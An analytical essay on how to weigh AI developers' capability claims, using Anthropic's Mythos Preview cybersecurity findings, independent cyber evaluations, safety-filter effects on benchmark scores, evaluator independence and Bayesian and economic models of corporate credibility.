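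Over 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, and publishing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify, so for some flaws they published a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a document. Even a slight change to the document gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly work out the document from the hash. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Anyone can then recalculate the hash and confirm that Anthropic already had the document in April. Publishing hashes stops a company from inventing its evidence later, but the documents could still be mistaken, and the company chooses which ones to include.

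Readers had to rely on a sample to judge how many serious flaws the model had found. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Carlini and colleagues estimated from this that the model had found over a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. But Anthropic was sending its contractors the most severe cases first, so the 198 may not have been representative of the rest.

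### Precaution or publicity

Some independent experts accepted Anthropic's reason for withholding the model. Willison (2026), for example, titled a post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Anthropic's own researchers later wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) that the model's skill at developing exploits was one of the main reasons for the restriction.

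Others thought the announcement worked mainly as advertising. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. Marcus argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that the model was only incrementally better than other recent ones. Fortune (2026) reported that some analysts saw such limited releases as marketing, although most agreed that AI had become dangerously good at hacking.

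Both readings can be true, since a company that sincerely fears misuse still benefits from the attention. Anthropic's conduct doesn't help much in choosing between them. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had said that wider access would depend on building good enough safeguards. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards. Both a cautious company and one that had used scarcity to build demand would do this.

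Withholding a product is better evidence of sincerity when it loses the company a lot of money. Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales, but it may not have had the computing capacity to serve many more customers, so it may have lost little revenue. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic planned to remove it from subscriptions after two weeks and restore it once capacity allowed, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

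Whatever the motive, withholding a model prevents the kind of checking that exposed Reflection 70B within days, so a reader shouldn't take "too dangerous to release" as extra evidence of ability. It's more useful to ask whether the developer let independent testers evaluate the model and publish the results, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

### Tests of exploiting and finding flaws

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested Mythos Preview soon after the announcement. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also used two simulated networks in which an attacker must complete a long series of steps. On the first, The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for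 Opus 4.6, the next best model.

AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview and tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as well. The table combines its two reports, the second of which is AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | The Last Ones, full completions | Cooling Tower, full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
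| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |

With only ten attempts each, neither of the newer version's leads over GPT-5.5 is statistically significant on its own. The networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI said it couldn't tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport suggests that Mythos Preview might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of benchmarks. Newport was right to want more evidence, but the results count against this suggestion because AISI designed the tests itself and the model did clearly better on them.

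In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, mostly tests of exploiting flaws, into a single scale. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. According to Epoch AI, some people had found the two models equal because they were looking at scores from an early version of Mythos Preview, or at benchmarks on which both models were already close to the maximum.

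This is good evidence of a real jump, though it is less independent of Anthropic than it looks. Epoch AI says much of the improvement came from four sets of tests: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's networks and SCONE-Bench. Anthropic supported the development of the first two, built SCONE-Bench and reported the model's 100% score on it. It had no part in making AISI's networks, but it supplied the model tested on them. For ExploitBench, Epoch AI could use public records of the full runs for every model except the April version of Mythos Preview, for which it had only average results.

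The evidence about finding flaws is harder to interpret. The number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organizations recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organizations had just received a large amount of free computing for the search, and an older model with the same amount might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already searched. The lead maintainer saw no sign that the model was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

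A fair test would give two models the same code and the same budget, then count the confirmed flaws. The closest test Epoch AI found was a private Anthropic benchmark, on which Mythos Preview caused a crash in 76.7% of cases and the later Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. That benchmark also gives credit for exploiting flaws, so it doesn't measure only the skill of finding them. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's practical advantage was probably fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws to repair first. Schneier's claim that it is "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models is stronger than this evidence supports.

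In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin was "50/50" on the question, after making an alarmed video about the model in April. The two halves of Anthropic's claim have very different support, which a single probability hides. Anthropic was right that the model was a leap in exploiting flaws. Its claim that the model was also a leap in finding them is unproven, although partners such as Mozilla thought it was as good as elite human researchers.

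### How many of the flaws were serious

Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of serious vulnerabilities is probably true, but the model rated many flaws too severely. In an update on May 22, also titled *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic (2026) reported that the model had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high or critical. Security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4%, or 1,094, deserved a high or critical rating. If the 89% agreement from April had held, at least 89% would have deserved one. Applying the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 gives nearly 3,900 serious flaws, though in May most of that total was still an extrapolation.

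About five months after the launch, Patrick Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of vulnerabilities in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. Among the flaws for which the ledger gave severity ratings from both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Maintainers may play down faults in their own software, but they also know best how people use it.

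Garrity also doubted Anthropic's figure for how many findings were real, because the ledger listed 245 as withdrawn and only 202 as fixed. This comparison is weaker because withdrawing a report can take a day while repairing a flaw can take months, so early outcomes will include a disproportionate number of withdrawals. Withdrawn reports made up 9% of the 2,736 findings in the ledger, close to the error rate Anthropic had reported, though that share could rise as maintainers examine the rest. Garrity's complaint about the record-keeping is more serious. Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 repaired flaws, more than twice as many as the ledger, and a company that asks people to trust unpublished findings should at least publish totals that agree.

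### Scores for a model behind filters

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the response to a request blocked by Fable 5's filters depended on how an evaluator reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Opus 4.8 answered automatically. Claude Code, the programming tool among these apps, recorded the switch in a separate log instead of in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. Most evaluators used the programming interface, where the model refused and they could either pass the question to Opus 4.8 or count a failure.

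Suppose the filters block a share *f* of the questions. Let *F* be Fable 5's success rate on the questions it answers and *O* be Opus 4.8's on the blocked ones. Then

blended score = (1 − *f*) × *F* + *f* × *O*

Counting refusals as failures sets *O* to zero. Neither method measures how Fable 5 would have done on the blocked questions.

On GPQA Diamond, Vals AI reported a blended score of 93.18% and a score of 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. The 37.6-point difference means that Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 75 of the 198 questions. Without filters, Fable 5 could have scored anywhere from 56% to 93% or more on its own. It would probably have scored near the top of that range, because Opus 4.8 is the weaker model and still got at least 85% of the blocked questions right.

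The filters matter much less for most other work. Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when it counted refusals as failures. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions, but on only 2% of its workplace tasks. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, compared models on just the tasks that Fable 5 had completed by itself. Fable 5 scored 22.8% on those and GPT-5.5 scored 23.8%. This comparison is fair, but only for subjects that the filters don't affect.

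These scores can also go out of date without a new model, since Anthropic can adjust the filters at any time. Nobody could repeat the tests for part of June, because US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, for all users on June 12, three days after their launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates their return to July 1. Later releases have reduced the problem without removing it. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 addressed complaints about blocked science questions, but when Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 in September, older models still produced about 4% of the output.

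Fable 5's scores on ordinary tasks are a good guide to Mythos 5 because the two versions share one underlying model. But Fable 5's filters intervene on hacking tasks, so its scores there don't show what Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic called Mythos 5's cybersecurity capabilities the strongest of any model in the world, and *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the launch, found no independent evaluations of Mythos 5. The public could therefore test almost everything about the model except the hacking ability that set it apart. In October, Anthropic began letting qualified security professionals apply for access to the newer Mythos 5.1, which will allow more people to test such claims, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

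### Evaluators who depend on the developer

An evaluator with early access can publish a result when nobody else can, so its independence is especially important. Most benchmark results already come from only one source, and restricting access to a model makes it harder for a second source to report its own.

| Tester | Who pays | Who grants access | Who publishes the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | UK government | Anthropic | AISI |
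| Artificial Analysis, before Fable 5's launch | Not stated in its report | Anthropic | Artificial Analysis |
| Project Glasswing partners | Anthropic, through free use | Anthropic | Partners, and Anthropic in summary |
| Contractors who check vulnerabilities | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, as totals |

AISI has the strongest position of these because it doesn't need Anthropic's money and publishes under its own name. It also reported results inconvenient for Anthropic, including the first version's failure on Cooling Tower and GPT-5.5's equal score on The Last Ones. But AISI doesn't explain in its posts what it may publish without the developer's consent. This matters because OpenAI had the right to review METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and a contract kept OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath secret for a time.

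The independence of Glasswing's partners is harder to judge. Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic in AI, so praise from them would be fairly convincing. But the partners received free use of the model, and any that found it disappointing had little reason to publish that. Favorable statements from a few partners are therefore weaker evidence than a report from every partner would be.

A developer can influence an evaluator that depends on it for access, even without paying it. The developer can give its next model to a friendlier tester, which would do serious harm to an evaluator whose business relies on publishing scores on launch day. There is no evidence that Anthropic threatened this or that Artificial Analysis softened its results. If developers had to give access on fixed terms, readers would have less need to wonder about such influence.

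### Testing before release and the Illinois audits

A developer can keep a model from the public and still have it tested. It could give an evaluator the model a week or more before the announcement, under a contract that guarantees the evaluator's right to publish everything except details that would help an attacker. The evaluator would choose private questions and run the model both in a common harness and in the developer's own. After release, the evaluator would repeat some of the tests to check that customers had received the same version. AISI's experience with two versions of Mythos Preview shows why this check is necessary.

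Anthropic has promised part of this. In June it said it would give US government testers wider early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, so that testers could evaluate the models before a broad release. The promise is voluntary and doesn't commit anyone to publishing the results, so if testers found that a company had exaggerated, the public might not find out. The promise also wouldn't cover claims about other abilities, such as office work.

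The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) groups SB 315 with laws that make developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. These audits are likely to examine whether a company follows its safety rules, and they probably won't repeat the coding or science tests whose scores it announces. An auditor might look at hacking tests if the company's framework uses them to decide whether to release a model. But an annual audit could come many months after a claim like the one about Mythos Preview, when most readers would already have decided whether to believe it.

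## Calculating how much a track record should count

When outsiders can't yet test a claim, as with most claims about Mythos Preview in April, a reader must decide how much the company's record should count. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, can turn that record into a number. In the example below, a careful company's announcement raises belief in a claim from 30% to 89%, while a careless company's raises it only to 50%. One good outside check then raises belief in either company's claim to at least 90%. The inputs are hard to choose because few companies have enough checked claims for anyone to measure their bias well, and a company that has always told the truth may have done so only because it hadn't yet had anything to gain by lying.

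### The odds calculation

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A reader starts with prior odds, which reflect how plausible the claim was before anyone announced it. The announcement then multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the announcement is if the claim is true than if it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

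Let *T* mean that the claim is true, *F* that it is false, and *A* that the company announces it. The vertical bar means "given that."

P(*T* | *A*) / P(*F* | *A*) = [P(*T*) / P(*F*)] × [P(*A* | *T*) / P(*A* | *F*)]

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a reader gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, so the prior odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. The claim might come from a careful company or a careless one. Each would announce a true result 95% of the time, but the careful company would announce a false result 5% of the time and the careless one 40% of the time.

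| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of the announcement | 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 | 0.95 / 0.40 = 2.4 |
| Odds after the announcement | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Belief after the announcement | 89% | 50% |
| Odds after a passed check with a likelihood ratio of 9 | 73 | 9.2 |
| Belief after the passed check | 99% | 90% |

The companies differ only in how often they announce false results. If a laboratory often achieves things that others can't, a reader should give its claims a starting probability above 30%, but that skill is no reason to think it catches its own mistakes.

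The name also matters less when the claim was already likely. A claim that starts at 90% rises to 99% if the careful company announces it and to 96% if the careless one does. If the claim starts at 5%, it rises to 50% and 11%, respectively.

Outsiders can't read the 5% or the 40% directly from a track record. They can count how many of a company's announced claims held up, but they rarely see the false results it caught and never announced. The share that held up also depends on how ambitious the claims were. If the careless company makes only safe claims that start with a 90% chance of being true, about 96% of them will hold up, compared with 89% for the careful company if it makes only bold claims that start at 30%. Ranking the two by that percentage would put the careless company first, so it's important to compare records on claims of similar difficulty.

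### What an outside check changes

A check has a likelihood ratio of 9 if, for example, true claims pass it 90% of the time and false ones 10%. In the table, such a check shrinks the gap between the two companies from 39 percentage points to less than 9. For most purposes, the company's name then matters little. But the careless company's claim is still 10% likely to be false, about seven times as likely as the careful company's. A hospital that could harm patients by relying on a false claim should still care about that difference.

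Multiplying by 9 is valid only if the check and the announcement go wrong for different reasons. Suppose half of the false claims are false because the model memorized the test answers. A re-run repeats that error, so those claims pass as often as true ones do. False claims overall then pass 50% of the time, and the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 1.8. Belief rises only to 94% for the careful company and 65% for the careless one. If memorization caused every false claim, passing the check would leave belief at the original 89% and 50%.

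A careful company may benefit even less from such a check. If it has already removed its bugs and copying errors, a larger share of its remaining mistakes will be ones that a re-run repeats. Adding testers doesn't help either, because the ratios from two checks, each 9, multiply to 81 only if the checks' errors are unrelated.

A check can also miss a model's weaknesses because it uses the same tests as the organization. Someone who re-ran only the tests DeepSeek listed for V4 might have confirmed every score without learning of the weaknesses that CAISI found with other tests.

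### Estimating one company's bias

The odds calculation treats a claim as either true or false, but a benchmark score can be a little too high or far too high. For scores, estimating by how many points a company's figures usually exceed outsiders' figures is more useful. The average of its past gaps is the simplest estimate, but it partly reflects luck when only a few scores have been checked.

SPAR's comparison suggests how much luck to expect. Individual gaps averaged +5.0 points, with a standard deviation of about 10.8 points if the pairs are independent.

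Now suppose that outsiders have checked nine of a company's scores and found them 10 points too high on average. Luck alone would give an average of nine gaps a standard error of 10.8 / √9, or 3.6 points. A sensible estimate therefore lies somewhere between the company's own average and the field's. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Let *n* be the number of checked scores, *σ* the standard deviation of individual gaps and *τ* the standard deviation of companies' true biases. The weight on the company's own average is

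*w* = *nτ*² / (*nτ*² + *σ*²)

and the estimate is

field average + *w* × (company's average − field average)

Assuming *τ* is 3 points, *w* = 81 / (81 + 116.6) = 0.41. The estimated bias is then 5 + 0.41 × 5, or about +7.

| Checked scores, averaging +10 | Weight on the company's own average | Estimated bias (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | +5.4 |
| 3 | 0.19 | +5.9 |
| 9 | 0.41 | +7.0 |
| 30 | 0.70 | +8.5 |
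| 100 | 0.89 | +9.4 |

The company's own record counts for half the estimate after about 13 checked scores. With nine scores, the 95% interval for its bias runs from about +2.5 to +11.6. That range includes the field's average of +5, so the record doesn't establish that this company is worse than others.

Even a well-measured bias is a weak guide to the next score. If the company announces 80%, the best forecast of an outsider's result is 73%, with a 95% range from about 51% to 95%. For a company with no record, the forecast would be 75%, with a range from 53% to 97%. Nine checks have therefore lowered the forecast by two points, and the range is still more than 40 points wide. Under these assumptions, differences between companies account for less than a tenth of the variation in the gaps between announced scores and outsiders' results. The two points matter more to someone comparing averages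 of many scores, because luck mostly cancels out in those averages.

The result depends heavily on *τ*. The same nine scores give an estimate of +5.4 if companies' biases differ by only 1 point, and +8.7 if they differ by 6 points. Researchers could estimate *τ* instead of guessing it, because SPAR charts the average gap for each developer, and its code is public, according to *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026). They would have to subtract the variation among those averages that is due to chance, or their estimate of *τ* would be too large.

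Nine scores may also contain less information than nine independent ones would, because a developer often publishes results for one model on many benchmarks, using the same harness and reasoning setting. If each pair of the developer's gaps had a correlation of 0.3, nine scores would contain less information than three independent ones, and the estimate would fall to about +6.

The field's average gap between reported and independent scores also varies by benchmark. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that developers' GPQA Diamond scores match independent runs, even though evaluators ask the questions differently. OpenAI's published test code sets the temperature to 1.0 and gives no system message (a general instruction placed before the question). Another widely available program uses 0.5 and tells the model that it is a helpful assistant. On that benchmark, a reader should start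 by expecting a gap near zero with very little scatter, and even a single gap of 10 points would call for an explanation.

Averages also hide rare, extreme failures. SPAR separately flags any gap more than three standard deviations from its benchmark's average, to keep data-entry errors from distorting the results. This precaution is reasonable, but it could flag a fabricated score too, and SPAR's own audit lists the arbitrary outlier thresholds among the most serious problems. A reader worried about fabrication should count such cases instead of averaging them. Small records are weak evidence here too. If a company has passed 20 checks without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. It would need 59 clean checks to bring that limit below 5%.

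### How credibility builds up and when it pays to spend it

These estimates treat a company's past claims as representative of its future ones. That's reasonable for careless errors, because sloppy testing will probably affect both minor and major announcements. It's much less reasonable for deliberate exaggeration, since a company can choose when to exaggerate.

In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), the economist Joel Sobel modeled someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser can show reliability only through actions, and becomes credible by repeatedly supplying accurate and valuable information. Even a dishonest adviser therefore has a reason to tell the truth for a while, but may eventually gain more by using that reputation to tell a lie the listener will believe.

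For example, suppose that getting caught making a false claim would cost an opportunistic company $100 million in lost business, and that outsiders would catch 80% of its false claims. A false claim then has an expected cost of $80 million. The company won't inflate a routine score to gain $20 million, but it might lie just before a funding round to gain $200 million. Its earlier scores were all accurate, as an honest company's would have been, so they have a likelihood ratio of 1 for telling the two apart.

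A reader can include this risk in the calculation. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the company is honest, in which case it announces false results only 5% of the time. If it is opportunistic, it announces this particular result 95% of the time whether or not the result is true. The chance that it would announce a false result is then

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14

The likelihood ratio falls from 19 to 6.8, so a reader's belief in a claim rises from 30% to 74% instead of 89%. A small chance of opportunism therefore removes much of the company's advantage on the claims where it would gain most from lying.

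An adviser who lies in Sobel's model risks exposure, but Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended the model to advisers whose private information is unreliable. Listeners then can't easily tell a lie from an honest mistake, and an opportunist can deceive them repeatedly "without ever being fully found out." Noise in benchmark scores can hide exaggeration in the same way. If the gaps between claimed and checked scores have a standard deviation of 10.8 points, outsiders would need to check about 50 scores before an average excess of 3 points became statistically significant. A company that wanted to exaggerate without getting caught would therefore do better to add a few points to every score than to invent one spectacular result.

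Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, ask what keeps a firm honest when customers can't judge quality before they buy and no court will enforce its promises. They assume that managers care only about money, and that if a firm cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next period and stops buying. A firm that sells at cost will still cheat, because it makes no profit on the future sales it would lose. To keep the firm honest, customers have to pay a price high enough that its future profits are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

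Let *H* be the firm's profit in each period if it stays honest, *K* its profit in the one period when it cheats, and *r* the interest rate per period. The honest profits continue forever and are worth *H* / *r* today. The cheating profit is worth *K* / (1 + *r*). The firm stays honest if

*K* / *H* < (1 + *r*) / *r*

At an interest rate of 5%, cheating is more profitable than honesty only if it earns more than 21 times the honest profit per period. At 25%, which might describe a startup that urgently needs money, the threshold falls to five times. Slow detection also lowers the threshold. If customers took four periods to notice instead of one, the firm would collect the cheating profit four times, and the threshold at 5% would fall from 21 to less than six.

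Klein and Leffler compare a brand to collateral, which the firm forfeits if it breaks its promise. The collateral has to be something the firm couldn't sell or use elsewhere, such as an expensive sign with its name on it. Advertising can therefore be evidence of quality even if it contains no facts about the product, since it shows that the firm has spent money it can recover only by keeping its customers. This is a better reason to trust famous companies than familiarity. It also suggests that an AI company's data centers are poor collateral compared with its customers' trust, because the company could rent out the data centers after a scandal but couldn't sell the trust.

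Reputation deters a company from making false claims only if outsiders are likely to detect them, the company expects to need its credibility for a long time, and the expected penalty is larger than the gain. For AI companies, at least one of these conditions often isn't met. Reuel and colleagues found that most benchmark scores have no second result that could expose an error. Detection alone isn't sufficient. Outsiders caught Meta's substitution with Llama 4 within days, but the model was free to download, so Meta had no price premium to lose.

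A company can also lose its reason to protect its reputation. Klein and Leffler point out that if everyone knows when a firm will close, it has no reason to be honest in its last period. Customers expect this and won't pay extra for quality then, so the firm has no reason to be honest in the period before either, and so on back to the start. If the closing date is uncertain, the firm can still have a reason to be honest. A company close to bankruptcy or sale, or one whose managers think the next model will decide the competition, deserves less trust than its record suggests.

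Readers may also fail to impose the penalty. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies a listener whose only source of information is one expert. The listener can threaten to ignore the expert after catching a lie, but that would hurt both of them, so both would rather forgive the lie and start again. The expert knows this, which weakens the threat. Something similar could happen when only one company has access to a powerful model, since customers and journalists would still want its next announcement. The threat is more credible when they can turn to a competitor or an outside tester.

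The more confidence readers require before they act, the less a reporter can exaggerate. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a manager who knows whether a project is strong and a chief executive who doesn't. Only 30% of projects are strong, and the executive approves a recommended project if it is at least 50% likely to be strong. The manager can recommend every strong project and 43% of the weak ones and still get approval. The executive then approves 60% of all projects, and half of those are weak. If the executive required 80% confidence, the manager could recommend only about 11% of the weak ones. The careless company in the earlier example announces 40% of its false results, close to the 43% limit for a reader who requires 50% confidence.

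Concern for reputation can make people less truthful. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) considers an honest adviser whom listeners suspect of favoring one answer. Giving that answer damages the adviser's reputation even if it turns out to be right, so an adviser who wants influence later may give the other answer even when the evidence is against it. An AI evaluator that relies on developers for access could face this problem. Confirming a developer's high score might look like favoritism, which gives the evaluator some reason to emphasize faults. Criticism of a developer is therefore weaker evidence of an evaluator's independence than it appears.

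In Morris's model, an adviser who is biased toward "yes" and has no future reputation to protect always answers "yes," so a "no" must come from an honest adviser, and listeners can trust it. Likewise, when a company reports that its new model failed at something customers want, readers can mostly believe the report, whatever the company's record. This doesn't apply to tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score may suit the company.

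### The objection that discounting protects incumbents

If readers discount claims from unknown companies, those companies will find it harder to attract customers and testers. Without tests they can't build a record, so readers keep discounting their claims. Established companies then keep their advantage even if the newcomers are equally honest. One finance paper received harsher reviews under an unknown author's name, which suggests this concern is realistic.

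Klein and Leffler's theory makes the objection stronger. In their model, customers won't buy from a firm that promises high quality at an unusually low price, because they infer that it has too little future profit to lose by cheating. They can't distinguish a newcomer that has found a cheaper way to make a good product from a cheat. Someone applying this reasoning to DeepSeek in January 2025 would have counted R1's low price against it, although its scores were accurate. But in the theory, reputation matters only for qualities that customers can't check before they buy, and DeepSeek let anyone download and test R1.

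The bias calculation gives even less reason to penalize newcomers for lacking a record. A company without checked scores should get the field's average correction of 5 points. Its next score is slightly harder to predict, but the 95% range is less than a point wider than with nine checks. A larger correction would need evidence that new companies exaggerate more than established ones, and SPAR's comparison didn't separate the two groups.

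A discount is easier to justify when a claim is either true or false and a false one would be profitable, such as a startup's claim of a breakthrough just before it raises money. The careless company's 50% in the example may then be about right for a startup with no record. Ignoring this just to be fair to newcomers would be unreasonable, because a reader who acts on a false claim bears the consequences. But the discount only justifies checking the claim before believing it, and doesn't justify dismissing it.

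An outside check also helps the newcomer more. In the example, passing one raises belief in the careless company's claim by 40 points and in the careful company's by about 10. If evaluators can run only one test and both claims matter equally, they should usually test the company with the weaker record. In practice, they have good reasons to start with famous companies, whose models have more users. They could still reserve part of their budget for striking claims from untested companies, so that honest newcomers can build a record.
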